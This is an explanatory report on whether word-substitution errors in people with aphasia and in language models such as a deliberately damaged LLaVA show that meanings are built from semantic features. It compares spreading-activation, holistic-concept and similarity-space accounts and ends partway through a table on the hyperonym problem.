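# Do a language model's word errors show that it builds meanings from semantic features?

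## What word errors, semantic features and similarity spaces are

A semantic substitution is an error in which the wrong word is related in meaning to the right one, as when someone looks at a picture of a cat and says "lion". Healthy speakers occasionally make these errors, and people who have had a stroke make them more often. Language models (programs that learn to predict the next piece of a text, some of which also accept pictures) make them too. Psychologists have long used such errors to study how people store word meanings, and a model's errors could be read the same way. Most of what is true of a cat is also true of a lion, except, roughly, that it lives in houses. A model that says "lion" for a cat may therefore represent "cat" as a bundle of properties and have left one out.

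That is only one explanation of the error, and there are at least two others.

The mislaid-property explanation relies on semantic features, which are components of meaning that many words share. Linguists write them with plus and minus signs: a cat is [+animate, +domesticated, +feline], a puma differs only in being [−domesticated], and a dog differs from a cat only in being [−feline]. On these three features, a lion is marked the same as a puma. If the cat's "domesticated" feature is lost or its sign is reversed, the resulting features fit "lion" at least as well as "cat".

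Alternatively, the speaker may store each word meaning as a holistic concept, a single unit with links to other units but no parts of its own. "Cat" is linked to "lion", "dog" and "mouse", so some of its activity spreads to them. In this case, "lion" became more active than "cat".

Another possibility is that there are no links either, only positions in a similarity space. A similarity space arranges items as points. Only the closeness of the points matters, and no axis has a meaning of its own, so rotating the whole arrangement leaves every prediction the same. On this account, the speaker aimed for the point for "cat", missed slightly, and produced the word at a neighboring point.

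The same three explanations could also account for other kinds of near miss, meaning any wrong output that shares most of its properties with the right one. A model that adds 36 and 59 and gets 85 has the last digit right and the first one wrong. As with the lion, it is unclear whether the model handled the digits separately or just produced a number close to 95.

### How a person gets from a picture to a word

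Lexical access is the process by which a speaker goes from a meaning to a particular word. Levelt, Roelofs and Meyer (1999), in *A theory of lexical access in speech production*, reported that speakers produce two or three words a second in fluent conversation and can easily start naming a clear picture within 600 milliseconds. In that time the speaker recognises the object, arrives at a meaning, selects a word for it, and assembles the sounds. The details are in dispute, but Cutler (2002), in *Lexical access*, reports that the rival models agree that retrieving the meaning and retrieving the sound are separate processes.

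Theories of word production disagree about how meaning is represented. *Lexical Access in Aphasic and Nonaphasic Speakers* (Dell, Schwartz and colleagues, 1997) applies to naming errors a model in which activity spreads from semantic features to words and from words to sounds. "Dog" becomes partly active whenever someone tries to say "cat", because the two share features. The model of Levelt and colleagues instead has whole concepts, each with its own entry in the mental dictionary. *Modeling the Mental Lexicon as Part of Long-Term and Working Memory* describes how a network of whole concepts can still put "dog" closer to "cat" than to "table", by association. So two well-developed theories of human speech allow someone to say "dog" for "cat", but only one of them uses features. This distinction is standard in the field, and a review, *Picture naming test through the prism of cognitive neuroscience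 and linguistics*, lists "componential vs. holistic" among the principles for classifying models of lexical access.

Much of the evidence comes from aphasia, a language impairment that follows brain damage, because healthy speakers make few errors. In Martin and Dell's *Maintenance Versus Transmission Deficits* (2019), eleven people without brain damage named 90 pictures and got 98% right on average. On the spreading-activation view, an aphasic error happens when the right unit fails to become more active than the wrong ones, either because the connections to it are too weak or because its activity fades too quickly. Both problems produce the same wrong word, so the errors alone don't show which one a patient has. To distinguish them, Martin and Dell made patients wait either one second or five before answering, reasoning that extra time should help if connections are weak and hurt if activity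 fades. Of the 27 patients they analysed, three did significantly better after the longer wait and three did significantly worse.

### How a language model gets from a hidden state to a word

A language model generates text in tokens, the units in its vocabulary, rather than words. A token may be a whole common word or a fragment of a rarer one. The usual method for building the vocabulary, byte-pair encoding, starts from small units such as single characters and keeps merging the pairs that occur together most often in a large body of text. *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients* (Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues, 2026) used LLaVA 1.6, a picture-reading model with a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens.

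Inside the model, the input passes through a stack of layers (40 of them in the language part of LLaVA). At each layer the model holds a hidden state for every position in the text, which is simply a long list of numbers, 5,120 of them in this case. Every token in the vocabulary also has a list of the same length, its output vector. To score a token, the model multiplies the last hidden state by the token's output vector, number by number, and adds up the results. The softmax then turns the scores into probabilities: raise the constant *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score, and divide each result by the total for the whole vocabulary. In symbols, with *h* for the last hidden state and $u_w$ for the output vector of token *w*:

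$$P(w \mid h) = \frac{e^{\,u_w \cdot h}}{\sum_{v} e^{\,u_v \cdot h}}$$

Suppose the vocabulary held only "cat", "lion" and "table", with scores of 5, 4 and 1. The softmax would give them probabilities of about 72%, 27% and 1%. Each extra point multiplies a token's odds against each of the others by about 2.7.

This model can output "lion" in two ways. Many systems pick the next token by a weighted random draw, and then "lion" comes up about a quarter of the time even though the model scores "cat" higher. Alternatively, something can shift the hidden state slightly so that "lion" scores higher than "cat", and the model then wrongly outputs "lion" even when it always takes the top token. An account of the model's errors has to distinguish these cases, because the first can occur when nothing has gone wrong inside the model.

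The formula is compatible with all three explanations of the lion, because the softmax uses only the final score. The output vector for "cat" could be a sum of vectors for "animate", "domesticated" and "feline", or it could be a list of numbers that has no meaningful parts and happens to lie near the list for "lion". A hidden state has 5,120 components, but these are just numbers, and nothing guarantees that any one of them stands for anything.

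LLaVA also has no counterpart to the human sound stage, a point Yang and colleagues emphasize. It goes directly from the hidden state to a token, and its vocabulary divides text according to frequency, regardless of pronunciation. Spelling can still produce what looks like a sound error. If the vocabulary splits "butterfly" after "butter", a model that has produced "butter" is one token away from "buttercup".

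### Classes of error, and the confusion table

Clinicians sort naming errors by how the wrong word relates to the right one. The Philadelphia Naming Test, a set of 175 pictures, has a scheme for doing this. In *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns*, Yang, Guan and colleagues (2026) used that scheme to classify the answers of 278 people with aphasia and of a copy of LLaVA they had deliberately damaged. The counts below are averages per patient.

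| Class of error | Relation to the right word | Example for "butterfly" | Example from the damaged model | Mean count out of 175 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic | Related in meaning, not in sound | "moth" | "corn" for peas | 7.3 |
| Formal (sound-alike) | Similar in sound, not in meaning | "buttercup" | "pair" for pear | 20.3 |
| Mixed | Both | "dragonfly" | "pencil" for pen | 1.6 |
| Unrelated | A real word with neither relation | "table" | "ideas" for tractor | 10.7 |
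| Non-word (neologism) | Not a word of the language | "flitterfly" | "sassd" for tractor | 14.0 |
| No response | Silence, a description, or "I don't know" | none | none | 38.4 |

The average patient named the other 82.7 pictures correctly. The errors that matter most for theories of meaning are semantic and mixed errors, which together come to fewer than nine, about a tenth of all the errors.

The classes are also coarser than they look. *Using word-picture verification to inform language impairment locus in chronic post-stroke aphasia* counts four different relations as semantic. For a picture of a cat, these are "dog" (another member of the category), "pet" (a broader term), "tabby" (a narrower one) and "whiskers" (an associate). They are not equally relevant to whether meanings are built from features. Removing the feature "feline" from "cat" leaves roughly the meaning of "pet". But whiskers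 are neither animate nor domesticated, so it is hard to see which feature a speaker could lose from "cat" and end up saying "whiskers". A link between whole concepts explains that error much more easily.

Researchers also disagree about how many classes there should be. *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients* splits non-words into two groups according to whether they sound like the target, which makes eight kinds of response instead of the earlier study's seven. *Unification of behavioural, computational and neural accounts of word production errors* started with fourteen. Failures to respond are particularly hard to classify. *Facilitating Word Retrieval in Aphasia* groups them with semantic errors because both probably arise before the speaker has found a word. In Dell's framework, however, severe damage at either the meaning stage or the sound stage can leave a patient unable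 to respond. If the first view is right, the table above understates how often the failure was one of meaning.

A confusion table keeps the detail that is lost when errors are grouped into classes. It has a row for each correct item and a column for each possible response, and each cell records how often that response was given for that item. The row for "cat" shows how many attempts came out as "cat", how many as "lion" and how many as "table". For 175 pictures and 32,000 possible tokens, the table has 5.6 million cells, nearly all of them empty, so it is practical to add them up into half a dozen classes. But a theory of features makes predictions about particular cells. Testing it requires knowing whether "cat" turns into "puma" under the same conditions in which "dog" turns into "wolf", which a total of 7.3 semantic errors can't show. Even the full table may not show whether meanings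 are built from features, because one can construct a table for four animals that features and distances alone predict equally well.

### Two things called a feature

The word "feature" has a second meaning in this subject. Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside neural networks, use it for a piece of a network's activity, though not consistently. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) reports that they apply the term to single neurons, directions in the space of hidden states, entries in a "dictionary" of directions that a second network learns, and nodes of a circuit. In this report, "model feature" covers all of these and means a direction or other component of a network's internal activity that researchers take to stand for one property.

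The direction is the most common version. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines the linear representation hypothesis as the claim that a fixed direction φ in the space of hidden states can represent a concept, and that projecting a hidden state *h* onto φ (computing φ·*h*) measures how strongly the concept is present. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the example of "furriness": the further a hidden state extends along that direction, the more strongly the model represents its input as furry. The direction has this interpretation because of how the trained model uses it in prediction. *Understanding AI from the Inside* treats the hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, not as a law.

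A linguist's feature is a claim about the meaning of a word, whereas a model feature is a claim about numbers in a machine, with a label that a researcher added afterwards. The lion error is largely supposed to tell us whether the two correspond, so using one word for both assumes the answer. Say a researcher finds a direction on which "cat", "lion" and "puma" all score high and "dog" scores low, and calls it the feline feature. Any group of points that sits well away from the others has some direction pointing towards it, so a similarity space with no meaningful axes could have a "feline" direction too. If the model then outputs "lion" for "cat", the label is therefore not enough to show that it kept a feline feature and lost a domestic one. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) treats the relation between extracted features and human concepts as an open question.

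The model might also represent "domesticated" in some less convenient form even if nobody finds a neat direction for it. And a successful search may not have a unique result. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* points out that formal methods for recovering hidden factors can only narrow them down to a family of equivalent descriptions, which differ in the order or scale of the factors, or sometimes in the coordinates used to express them.

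### Three claims of rising strength

People who say a model "has features" may mean any of three things, and a lot of disagreement comes from switching between these meanings.

The weakest is graded similarity, where the model confuses two items more often the closer they are. For example, "cat" becomes "lion" more often than it becomes "table". All three explanations predict this, so it doesn't favour features over the other two. Features predict it because, as *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* notes, inputs with similar patterns of feature activity end up near one another.

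Factorial arrangement is a stronger claim. It holds that the items sit in the space as combinations of properties, so that changing one property is the same shift for every item. Writing *v* for an item's position, the step from cat to puma should match the step from dog to wolf:

$$v_{\text{puma}} - v_{\text{cat}} \approx v_{\text{wolf}} - v_{\text{dog}}$$

In a similarity space, "puma" can be near "cat" and "wolf" near "dog" even if the step from "cat" to "puma" points in quite a different direction from the step from "dog" to "wolf".

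The strongest claim is that the model has separable components, parts of the representation that it reads, changes or loses independently of the others. Damage to a separable "domesticated" component would make the model replace "cat" with "puma" and "dog" with "wolf", but each replacement would still belong to the same animal family. A factorial arrangement does not guarantee separable components. Properties could be arranged this way in a model's hidden states without the later layers using them separately, just as a theatre usher who has memorised where each guest sits never uses the row numbers.

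Researchers test the two stronger claims in different ways. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) distinguishes linear structure as measurement from linear structure as intervention. In measurement, a simple classifier called a probe extracts a property from the hidden state. In intervention, the researcher pushes the hidden state along a direction and observes the effect on the output. A probe can help show how the items are arranged, but only an intervention, a deliberate change to the model's internal activity or weights, can show that the model depends on one property separately from the rest.

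There are three positions on what word errors can show about how a model represents meaning. The first is that errors reveal features, because the substitutions a model makes, and those it avoids, reflect the properties into which its meanings divide. The second is that similarity is enough to explain the errors, because any system that places related words close together will produce near misses, whether or not its representations have parts. The third is that errors alone cannot settle the question, because different internal organisations can produce the same confusion table, and only tests on the model's internals can tell them apart.

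## The view that errors reveal features

Psychologists have learned from speech errors that the sound of a word has parts. Dell, Nozari and Oppenheim, in *Word Production*, give the example of a speaker who means to say "York library" and says "lork yibrary". Two consonants have swapped places and the other sounds have stayed where they were. This mistake makes sense if people assemble words from smaller sounds and occasionally put one in the wrong place, but it would be strange if they stored the sound of each word as a single unit. People who think that errors reveal semantic features apply the same reasoning to meaning.

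Semantic features are harder to detect in errors, because nobody can hear a component of meaning move from one word to another. A speaker who has lost the feature "domesticated" from "cat" still says a whole, well-formed word, so the evidence has to come from patterns across many errors. Caramazza and Berndt (1978), in *Semantic and Syntactic Processes in Aphasia*, reviewed the early studies and concluded that brain damage can disrupt some types of semantic feature and not others. If they are right, semantic features are separable in the strong sense that a person can lose one type and keep the rest.

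### How shared features let the wrong word win

Dell's spreading-activation model implements the idea as a network with three layers of units, which stand for semantic features, words and phonemes (speech sounds). Each unit has an activation level, and each connection has a weight and runs in both directions. At every time step, a unit takes each neighbour's activation, multiplies it by the weight of the connection, and adds the result to its own. Activation also decays, and every step adds random noise.

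Naming a picture of a cat goes like this:

1. The semantic units for "cat" receive a jolt of activation.
2. Activation spreads for a fixed time. "Dog" and "rat" become partly active because they share semantic units with "cat". Some activation also reaches the phonemes and flows back up, which helps "mat" and gives "rat" a second boost.
3. The model selects the most active noun.
4. That noun gets a jolt of its own, activation spreads again, and the model selects the most active phonemes.

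A made-up example shows how the model can select "dog" instead of "cat" at step 3. Suppose "cat" has four semantic units (four legs, furry, pet, meows) and "dog" shares the first three. If each unit has an activation of 1 and each connection has a weight of 0.05, then in one time step "cat" receives 0.20 and "dog" receives 0.15. The model selects "dog" only if noise makes up the difference of 0.05. "Table", which shares only the legs, receives 0.05, so noise would have to make up 0.15. If damage weakens every connection to 0.01, "cat" receives 0.04 and "dog" 0.03, and the same amount of noise has to make up only 0.01. The gap between "cat" and "table" also shrinks, to 0.03, which is why severe damage produces unrelated errors too.

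With weights of about 0.04 to 0.06, the full model performs like healthy speakers, who make few errors, almost all of them semantic. Dell and colleagues describe a test in which researchers fitted the model to 94 people with aphasia by adjusting only two weights per patient, one between features and words and one between words and phonemes. The fitted models accounted for 94.5% of the variance in how often the patients gave each of six kinds of response. One patient named 58% of the pictures correctly and produced non-words for 35%. With weights of 0.034 and 0.011, the model gave 55% and 34%.

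*An evaluation of a computational model of lexical access*, a comment on the 1997 version of the model, reports that it fits the patient data poorly and that its inventors' conclusions wouldn't follow even if it were accurate. Even a perfect fit would give little support to semantic features. One of the model's six response categories covers all purely semantic errors, so the fit concerns how often a patient says something like "dog" for "cat", but not which words the patient says. Dell and colleagues note that "dog" could become active either through shared features or through other connections between the two concepts. A feature-based account must also explain why someone who activates every feature of "cat", and therefore every feature of "animal", doesn't say "animal". This is called the hyperonym problem. Dell's model assumes that words have semantic features, so it shows that features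 could produce the errors people make, but not that they do.

### One kind of error, several kinds of damage

Individual patients provide more direct evidence. Hillis, Rapp and colleagues (1990), in *Selective impairment of semantics in lexical processing*, studied a man known as KE, whose errors were nearly always related in meaning to the right answer. He named pictures aloud and in writing, read words aloud, wrote to dictation, matched words to pictures, and named objects by touch. The rates and types of error were very similar in all these tasks. The tasks have little in common except that they all involve the meaning of a word, so the natural conclusion is that KE's illness had damaged the meanings themselves and he had to rely on what remained of them.

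In *The Compositionality of Lexical Semantic Representations*, Hillis and Caramazza (1995) presented evidence that semantic errors in object naming can also come from damage to input processes, before the speaker reaches a meaning, or to output processes, after it. Both kinds of damage can lead to similar errors. They treated the errors as clues that word meanings are compositional, or made of parts.

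A feature account is appealing because it covers all three kinds of damage with one rule: the speaker says the available word that best matches the features they have. If the damage is on the input side, the speaker gets only some of the cat's properties from the picture, and "furry animal with four legs" fits "dog" as well as "cat". If the damage is to the meaning, the stored bundle of features is incomplete and the result is the same. If the damage is on the output side, the bundle is complete but the speaker can't retrieve the word "cat", and "dog" matches more of the bundle than any other available word.

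The output case is awkward for the position, though, because the patient has lost no features. If "cat" can't be retrieved, any mental store in which "dog" is its nearest neighbour would produce the same error. So a semantic error in naming doesn't by itself show that a feature is missing. The case that KE's meanings are damaged rests on comparing tasks, which shows where the damage is but not whether those meanings have parts.

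### Networks whose meanings are features by design

Hinton and Shallice (1991) built a system that definitely had semantic features, then damaged it to see what errors it would make. Plaut and Shallice (1993) described and extended this work in *Deep dyslexia*. Deep dyslexia is a reading disorder that follows brain damage. Patients make semantic errors, such as reading RIVER as "ocean", and visual errors, such as reading SCANDAL as "sandals". The puzzle was why patients who make semantic errors almost always make visual ones too.

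Hinton and Shallice trained a network on 40 short words from five categories: indoor objects, animals, body parts, foods and outdoor objects. Its input units stood for letters in particular positions. Its output units stood for 68 semantic features that the researchers had written by hand, such as "has-legs", "made-of-metal" and "found-on-farms". The average word had about 15 of these features. Other units, called "clean-up" units, exchanged activity with the feature units. After about 1,000 passes through the word list, the network produced the right features for every word. Each word's meaning had become an attractor, a pattern that the network settles into from any roughly similar one.

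The researchers then removed units or connections, or added noise to the weights. The damaged network usually produced a set of features that matched no word exactly, so they treated the 68 feature values as a vector and chose the word whose vector pointed in the most similar direction (the highest cosine). They accepted that word as the network's answer only if its cosine was above 0.8 and at least 0.05 higher than the next-best word's. Otherwise they counted the response as an omission.

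Damage almost anywhere in the network produced both semantic errors (CAT as "dog") and visual errors (CAT as "cot") more often than expected by chance. When the researchers cut all the connections from the feature units to the clean-up units, the network got 40% of the words right and gave no usable answer for the rest. In 92% of those failures, its output was still closest to the right category, compared with 20% expected by chance. A network with features can evidently fail to produce a word and still keep much of its meaning.

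A network of this sort can also have features throughout and still produce mostly whole words. In an earlier, smaller network by Hinton and Sejnowski, removing one intermediate unit at a time made 1.4% of the responses wrong, and 59% of the wrong responses were the exact meaning of another word. So it doesn't count against features that people and language models say "lion" rather than some mixture of a cat and a lion.

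All this supports the position less than it might seem to. The researchers built the features into the simulation, and Plaut and Shallice doubt that people have separate units for things like "found-on-farms". They think the simulation needs three things: words with similar meanings must have similar representations, words with similar spellings must too, and spelling must be unrelated to meaning. A similarity space could meet all three, and even the simulation's rule for reading off an answer picks the closest vector.

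One of the network's results is also a reason for caution about evidence from selective damage. After one type of lesion, the network read 75% of the food words correctly and no more than 34% of the words in any other category. The same lesion had no such effect in a second copy of the network, which differed only in its random starting weights. A neuropsychologist who saw the first copy's pattern in a patient might well conclude, wrongly, that the brain stores the features of food separately.

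Features matter more in Plaut and Shallice's account of abstract words. Deep dyslexic patients generally find abstract words such as JUSTICE harder to read than concrete words such as TABLE, though Plaut and Shallice mention one patient who read abstract words better. They attribute the general pattern to concrete words having richer meanings. This explanation depends on how much each meaning contains, not only on which meanings are similar.

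### Swans with four legs

The best human evidence for this view comes from semantic dementia, a disease in which parts of both temporal lobes gradually waste away. Patients lose their knowledge of what things are, but their speech stays grammatical and they remember day-to-day events fairly well. In *Structure and Deterioration of Semantic Memory*, Rogers, Lambon Ralph and colleagues (2004) analysed how 15 patients named 48 drawings in 57 sessions over several years. As the disease progressed, patients more often gave no name at all, or a correct but more general one, such as "animal" for a dog. Semantic errors, such as "dog" for a pig, became more common at first, then less common in the most severe quarter of the sessions. Patients rarely gave a name from the wrong domain, such as a tool for an animal.

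A feature account explains this sequence well. Early on, the patient loses the details that distinguish a pig from a dog, and so uses the more familiar name. Later, the patient retains too little detail to identify any particular animal, but enough to say "animal".

Drawings give more detailed evidence than names because they show individual properties. Three patients drew 56 animals and objects, either from the name or from memory after counting to 15. The researchers checked each drawing against a list of visual features and compared it with drawings by four healthy people. The patients almost never left out features that most animals share, but were much more likely to leave out distinctive ones. They also added features that didn't belong, and they were most likely to add shared ones, such as four legs on a swan.

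The patient's four-legged swan is a new combination of some of the swan's properties and some borrowed from other animals. If the patient had slipped from "swan" to a neighbouring holistic concept, the drawing should show a real animal, such as a duck or a dog. The combination is hard to explain if each concept is a single unit that a person either reaches or misses. In the evidence on meaning, it is the closest parallel to the speech error "lork yibrary".

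However, Rogers and colleagues don't believe in stored features. They trained a network to connect the appearance, name and description of 48 invented objects. The outer units stood for properties such as "has wheels", but nobody assigned meanings to the middle units, and none of them corresponded to a single property. The researchers describe the learned meanings as "points in a high-dimensional space". When they removed 10% to 35% of the connections, the network made much the same naming errors as the patients. In the drawing task, like the patients, it left out distinctive features and added shared ones.

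They explain this by the size of regions in the space. The network produces "has stripes" only when its internal state is close to the point for "zebra", but it produces the properties that all animals share when its state is anywhere in the large region that animals occupy. Damage makes the state drift. A small drift moves it out of the zebra's region and towards the horse's, and only a very large one moves it out of the animal region. Distinctive properties are therefore lost first, even though the network has no separate component for stripes that damage could remove.

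A test with fruit favours this explanation. Patients with semantic dementia are normally better at sorting things into living and man-made than into narrower groups, which suggests that general properties such as "living" survive damage best. In the network, though, the points for fruits lie closer to household objects and tools than to animals, so Rogers and colleagues predicted that patients would do better with the narrower groups when sorting fruit. The results with pictures matched this prediction. The most severely affected patients did no better than chance at sorting fruits and vegetables as living or man-made, but made almost no mistakes in separating them from land animals and birds. (The results with words were less clear, partly because few severely affected patients did that version.) If "living" were a component that survives damage because it is general, it should survive for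 fruit as well as for animals.

A defender of features can reply that the network still has to produce "has stripes" and "has legs" as separate outputs, so its space must be organised in a way that makes individual properties recoverable. That seems right, but a property can be recoverable from a point without being stored as a separable component. The drawings are strong evidence against holistic concepts but hardly any evidence against a space of points.

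### Feature lists and the speed of naming

Healthy people rarely make semantic errors, but their naming times may reflect the same competition between words. *Semantic distance effects on object and action naming* (Vigliocco, Vinson and colleagues, 2002) started from lists of features that English speakers had written for 456 words. A self-organising map, a type of network that places words with similar lists near each other, converted the lists into distances between words. Then 40 people named objects and 54 people named actions, in blocks of eight different pictures. In some blocks, all the pictures came from a single field, such as body parts. Others mixed two fields that were either fairly close, such as body parts and clothing (13.5 units apart on average), or further apart, such as body parts and vehicles (18.5 units).

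The closer in meaning the pictures in a block were, the longer people took to name them, whether they showed objects or actions. Category boundaries alone can't explain this, because people were slower when body parts were mixed with clothing than when they were mixed with vehicles.

The number of errors, on the other hand, didn't differ between the three kinds of block. But the count is a poor measure of semantic substitution. It covered 6.9% of all trials and included stumbles and trials where the equipment missed the start of a word, so a real difference in semantic errors could easily have gone unnoticed. Vigliocco and colleagues also cite separate work by Vigliocco and Vinson in which the same sort of distance did predict semantic errors such as "hand" for "foot", even after allowing for how alike the pictures looked.

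But the map reduces each pair of feature lists to a single number. Two pairs of words can differ in completely different properties and still be equally far apart, and the experiment treats them alike. The naming times are therefore evidence for graded similarity, and for feature lists as a good way to measure it. A stronger conclusion would require distances from feature lists to predict errors better than distances from a source without features, such as a record of which words tend to occur in the same texts.

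### The same argument for a language model

For a language model, the argument starts from the score that each token gets when the model multiplies its output vector by the last hidden state. Suppose that both are sums of model features, and that each model feature corresponds to a semantic feature. Write $\varphi_f$ for the direction of feature *f*, $a_f$ for the amount of it in the hidden state, and $b_{w,f}$ for the amount in the output vector of word *w*. If the directions have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, then

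$$u_w \cdot h = \sum_f a_f \, b_{w,f}$$

so each feature adds its own term to the score, whatever the other features are doing.

Take a vocabulary of four words and the features animate, domesticated and feline, with +1 for a plus sign and −1 for a minus sign. "Cat" is (+1, +1, +1), "lion" is (+1, −1, +1), "dog" is (+1, +1, −1) and "wolf" is (+1, −1, −1). The softmax then gives these probabilities when the model tries to name a cat:

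| "Domesticated" in the hidden state | cat | lion | dog | wolf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact (+1) | 77.6% | 10.5% | 10.5% | 1.4% |
| Missing (0) | 44.0% | 44.0% | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| Reversed (−1) | 10.5% | 77.6% | 1.4% | 10.5% |

Losing the feature makes "cat" and "lion" equally likely, and getting its sign wrong makes "lion" clearly more likely. In both cases the answer is probably still a feline, because the other two features are unchanged. On this view, Yang and colleagues' damaged copy of LLaVA made the same kind of error when it answered "corn" for peas. A model that answers 85 for 36 + 59 would also be making this kind of error, if it represents the tens digit separately from the units digit. A real model has far more than three features, and their directions won't all be at right angles, so changing one would also change others. The basic claim still holds if those other changes are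 small enough.

### What the position has to predict

Without further restrictions, this argument can fit any error, because someone can always think of a feature that the wrong word shares with the right word and another that it doesn't. Researchers therefore have to choose the features before looking at the errors, for example from lists like the ones Vigliocco and colleagues used. Predicting that distinctive properties disappear before shared ones doesn't strengthen the argument either, since Rogers and colleagues' network behaves that way without stored features.

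A better prediction is that the same change recurs across different items. In the example, "cat" and "lion" differ only in "domesticated", and so do "dog" and "wolf". The odds within each pair therefore depend on that one feature, and for any hidden state whatsoever

$$\frac{P(\text{cat})}{P(\text{lion})} = \frac{P(\text{dog})}{P(\text{wolf})}$$

If a change of context or damage to the model doubles the odds of "lion" over "cat", it should also double the odds of "wolf" over "dog".

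The equation also implies that the relative likelihood of a double error is the product of those of the two single errors. In the intact row of the table, "lion" and "dog" are each 0.135 times as likely as "cat", and "wolf", which gets two features wrong, is 0.018 times as likely (0.135 × 0.135). Real words differ in many small ways, so no single set of four words will fit exactly, but the relation should hold on average over many sets. If a model produced "wolf" as often as "lion" in error, that would be a problem for this view.

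These predictions concern how the words are arranged. To show that the model also uses the properties separately, researchers have to change one property inside the model. They might find a candidate direction for "domesticated" with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks hidden states down into possible features. Reversing that direction should turn "cat" into "lion" and "dog" into "wolf" but leave "table" unchanged. If it turned "cat" into "lion" but "dog" into "cat", the direction would not be a "domesticated" component, even if the label had seemed to fit.

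## The view that similarity is enough

Nobody in this debate disputes that people confuse related words more often than unrelated ones. On the similarity view, the similarity between two words is enough to explain why one is mistaken for the other.

Psychologists defend a version of this view based on holistic concepts, while people who study neural networks defend one in which meanings are points in a similarity space. Evidence can count against one version without counting against the other. For instance, the swan with four legs is a problem for holistic concepts but not for points in a similarity space.

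### CAT as a single unit

In the theory of Levelt and colleagues, each whole concept is a node in a network. The node CAT has labelled links to other nodes, such as an "is a" link to ANIMAL, and a link to its lemma, which is the dictionary entry for the word "cat" without its sound. Naming a cat then works roughly like this:

1. The speaker recognises the animal, activates CAT and marks it as the concept to express.
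2. Activation spreads along the links to related concepts, and from each concept to its own lemma.
3. The lemmas compete. At any moment, a lemma's chance of selection is its share of the total activation of all the lemmas.
4. The speaker's language system checks that the winning lemma belongs to the marked concept.

To see how "dog" becomes a competitor, suppose that CAT has a direct link to DOG and none to TABLE. CAT stays at an activation of 1, each link passes on a tenth of a node's activation at every time step, and nothing decays. After one step, DOG and the lemma "cat" each have 0.1. After two steps, "cat" has 0.2, "dog" has 0.01, and "table" has 0, so "dog" has 4.8% of the lemmas' total activation. The related word therefore competes with "cat" and the unrelated one doesn't, even though the network contains no list of what cats and dogs have in common.

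Related words do seem to become active in this way, even when the speaker makes no mistake. Levelt (1993), in *Lexical Access in Speech Production*, describes an experiment in which people named pictures and occasionally heard a word or a made-up word about 73 milliseconds after the picture appeared. They had to press a button to show whether it was a real word. Having to name a picture slowed this decision by an average of 256 milliseconds for unrelated words, such as "house" during a picture of a sheep, and by 362 milliseconds for related words, such as "goat". For words that sound like the related word, such as "goal", the delay was 254 milliseconds, no different from the delay for unrelated words. "Goat" had apparently become active as a meaning or a dictionary entry, but its sounds had not. This result is hard to reconcile with Dell's model, in which activation spreads to the sounds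 of every competitor. It is weak evidence about features, because "goat" could have become active through features that it shares with "sheep".

The check in step 4 explains why people so rarely say the competitor aloud. Normally an active "dog" only slows the speaker down. A semantic substitution occurs only if the check fails or the speaker marks the wrong concept. Another paper by Levelt (1993) cites a count by Garnham and colleagues, who found 86 wrong-word errors in 200,000 spoken words, or about one in every 2,300.

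The theory can produce semantic substitutions, but Levelt and colleagues developed it mostly from measurements of how quickly people speak rather than from errors, and they claim only that it handles some of the main observations about speech errors. Theorists also choose how strong the links are. Someone who sees that patients say "lion" for "cat" can always add a link between the two, just as a feature theorist can always propose another feature.

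### Why doesn't the speaker say "parent"?

The best-known argument for holistic concepts is that they avoid the hyperonym problem, the puzzle of why a speaker who means "mother" doesn't say "parent". A hyperonym is a more general word whose meaning follows from a more specific one, as "parent" follows from "mother". Suppose "parent" requires the features [+human, +has a child] and "mother" requires those two plus [+female]. If speakers retrieve every word whose conditions the concept meets, anyone who means "mother" will also retrieve "parent". Levelt, who posed the problem, thought it affected every theory published at the time.

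He posed the hyperonym problem, but his own first answer to it kept semantic features. He proposed a specificity principle, under which the speaker selects the most specific word whose conditions the concept meets. That rules out "animal" for a bear. To rule out "bear" when the speaker only means an animal, he added a core principle, under which each word has its own core condition that the concept must satisfy before the speaker can retrieve the word. He was also working with Ardi Roelofs and Manfred Bierwisch on a network in which some components could block a word.

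Roelofs preferred to abandon semantic features, a position called nondecomposition. If MOTHER is one node with its own lemma, a speaker who means MOTHER has no list of conditions for "parent" to satisfy. Some activation spreads to "parent" through the link between the concepts, but "parent" is then an ordinary competitor, as "dog" is for "cat".

There are other arguments for nondecomposition. "Mother" and "female parent" have the same features, so it is unclear how a speaker who starts from features would ever choose the phrase. A speaker who starts from whole concepts activates either MOTHER or the pair FEMALE and PARENT. Nobody has produced an agreed list of basic components, and most words resist exact definition. The component "feline", for example, barely analyses the meaning of "cat". If "mother" contained "parent", a child would also presumably need the idea of a parent before learning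 "mother", which seems backwards.

I find the point about phrases stronger than the others, but none of them shows that people lack features.

 They show that a theory of speech can manage without them.

Roelofs (1993) also tested the idea experimentally, in *Testing a non-decompositional theory of lemma retrieval in speaking*, by having people name pictured actions while ignoring a verb printed across the picture. For example, a picture of someone drinking might have "eat" or "sip" printed on it. "Eat" is a cohyponym of "drink", meaning that both fall under a more general verb, and if another picture in the experiment shows eating, "eat" is also a possible answer. "Sip" is a hyponym, a more specific kind of drinking. In Roelofs's model only possible answers compete, so "eat" should slow people down. "Sip" should speed them up, because activation flows from SIP to DRINK and "sip" isn't a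 possible answer. Both predictions held, and the sizes of the effects also matched the model.

The result with hyponyms counts against one defence of features. Bierwisch and Schreuder (1992) had proposed an inhibitory channel from each word to its hyperonyms, so that an active "mother" suppresses "parent". If so, reading "sip" should suppress "drink" and slow people down, but Roelofs found that it sped them up. This refutes the channel, at least in its simple form, but not features, since reading "sip" would also activate the features it shares with "drink", and that should help too.

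A better defence came from Bowers (1999), whose reply to Levelt and colleagues, *Grossberg and colleagues solved the hyperonym problem over a decade ago*, argued that existing models with decomposed meanings had already solved a formally equivalent problem. The equivalent problem arises in word recognition, where someone who reads "myself" has also seen every letter of "my", yet recognises the longer word. Stephen Grossberg's networks solve it by making words with more parts harder to activate fully but stronger once fully activated.

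A simple scoring rule shows that this can work. Count the features that a word shares with the intended meaning, and divide by one more than the number of features the word has:

| Intended meaning | Score for "mother" (3 features) | Score for "parent" (2 features) |
|---|---|---|
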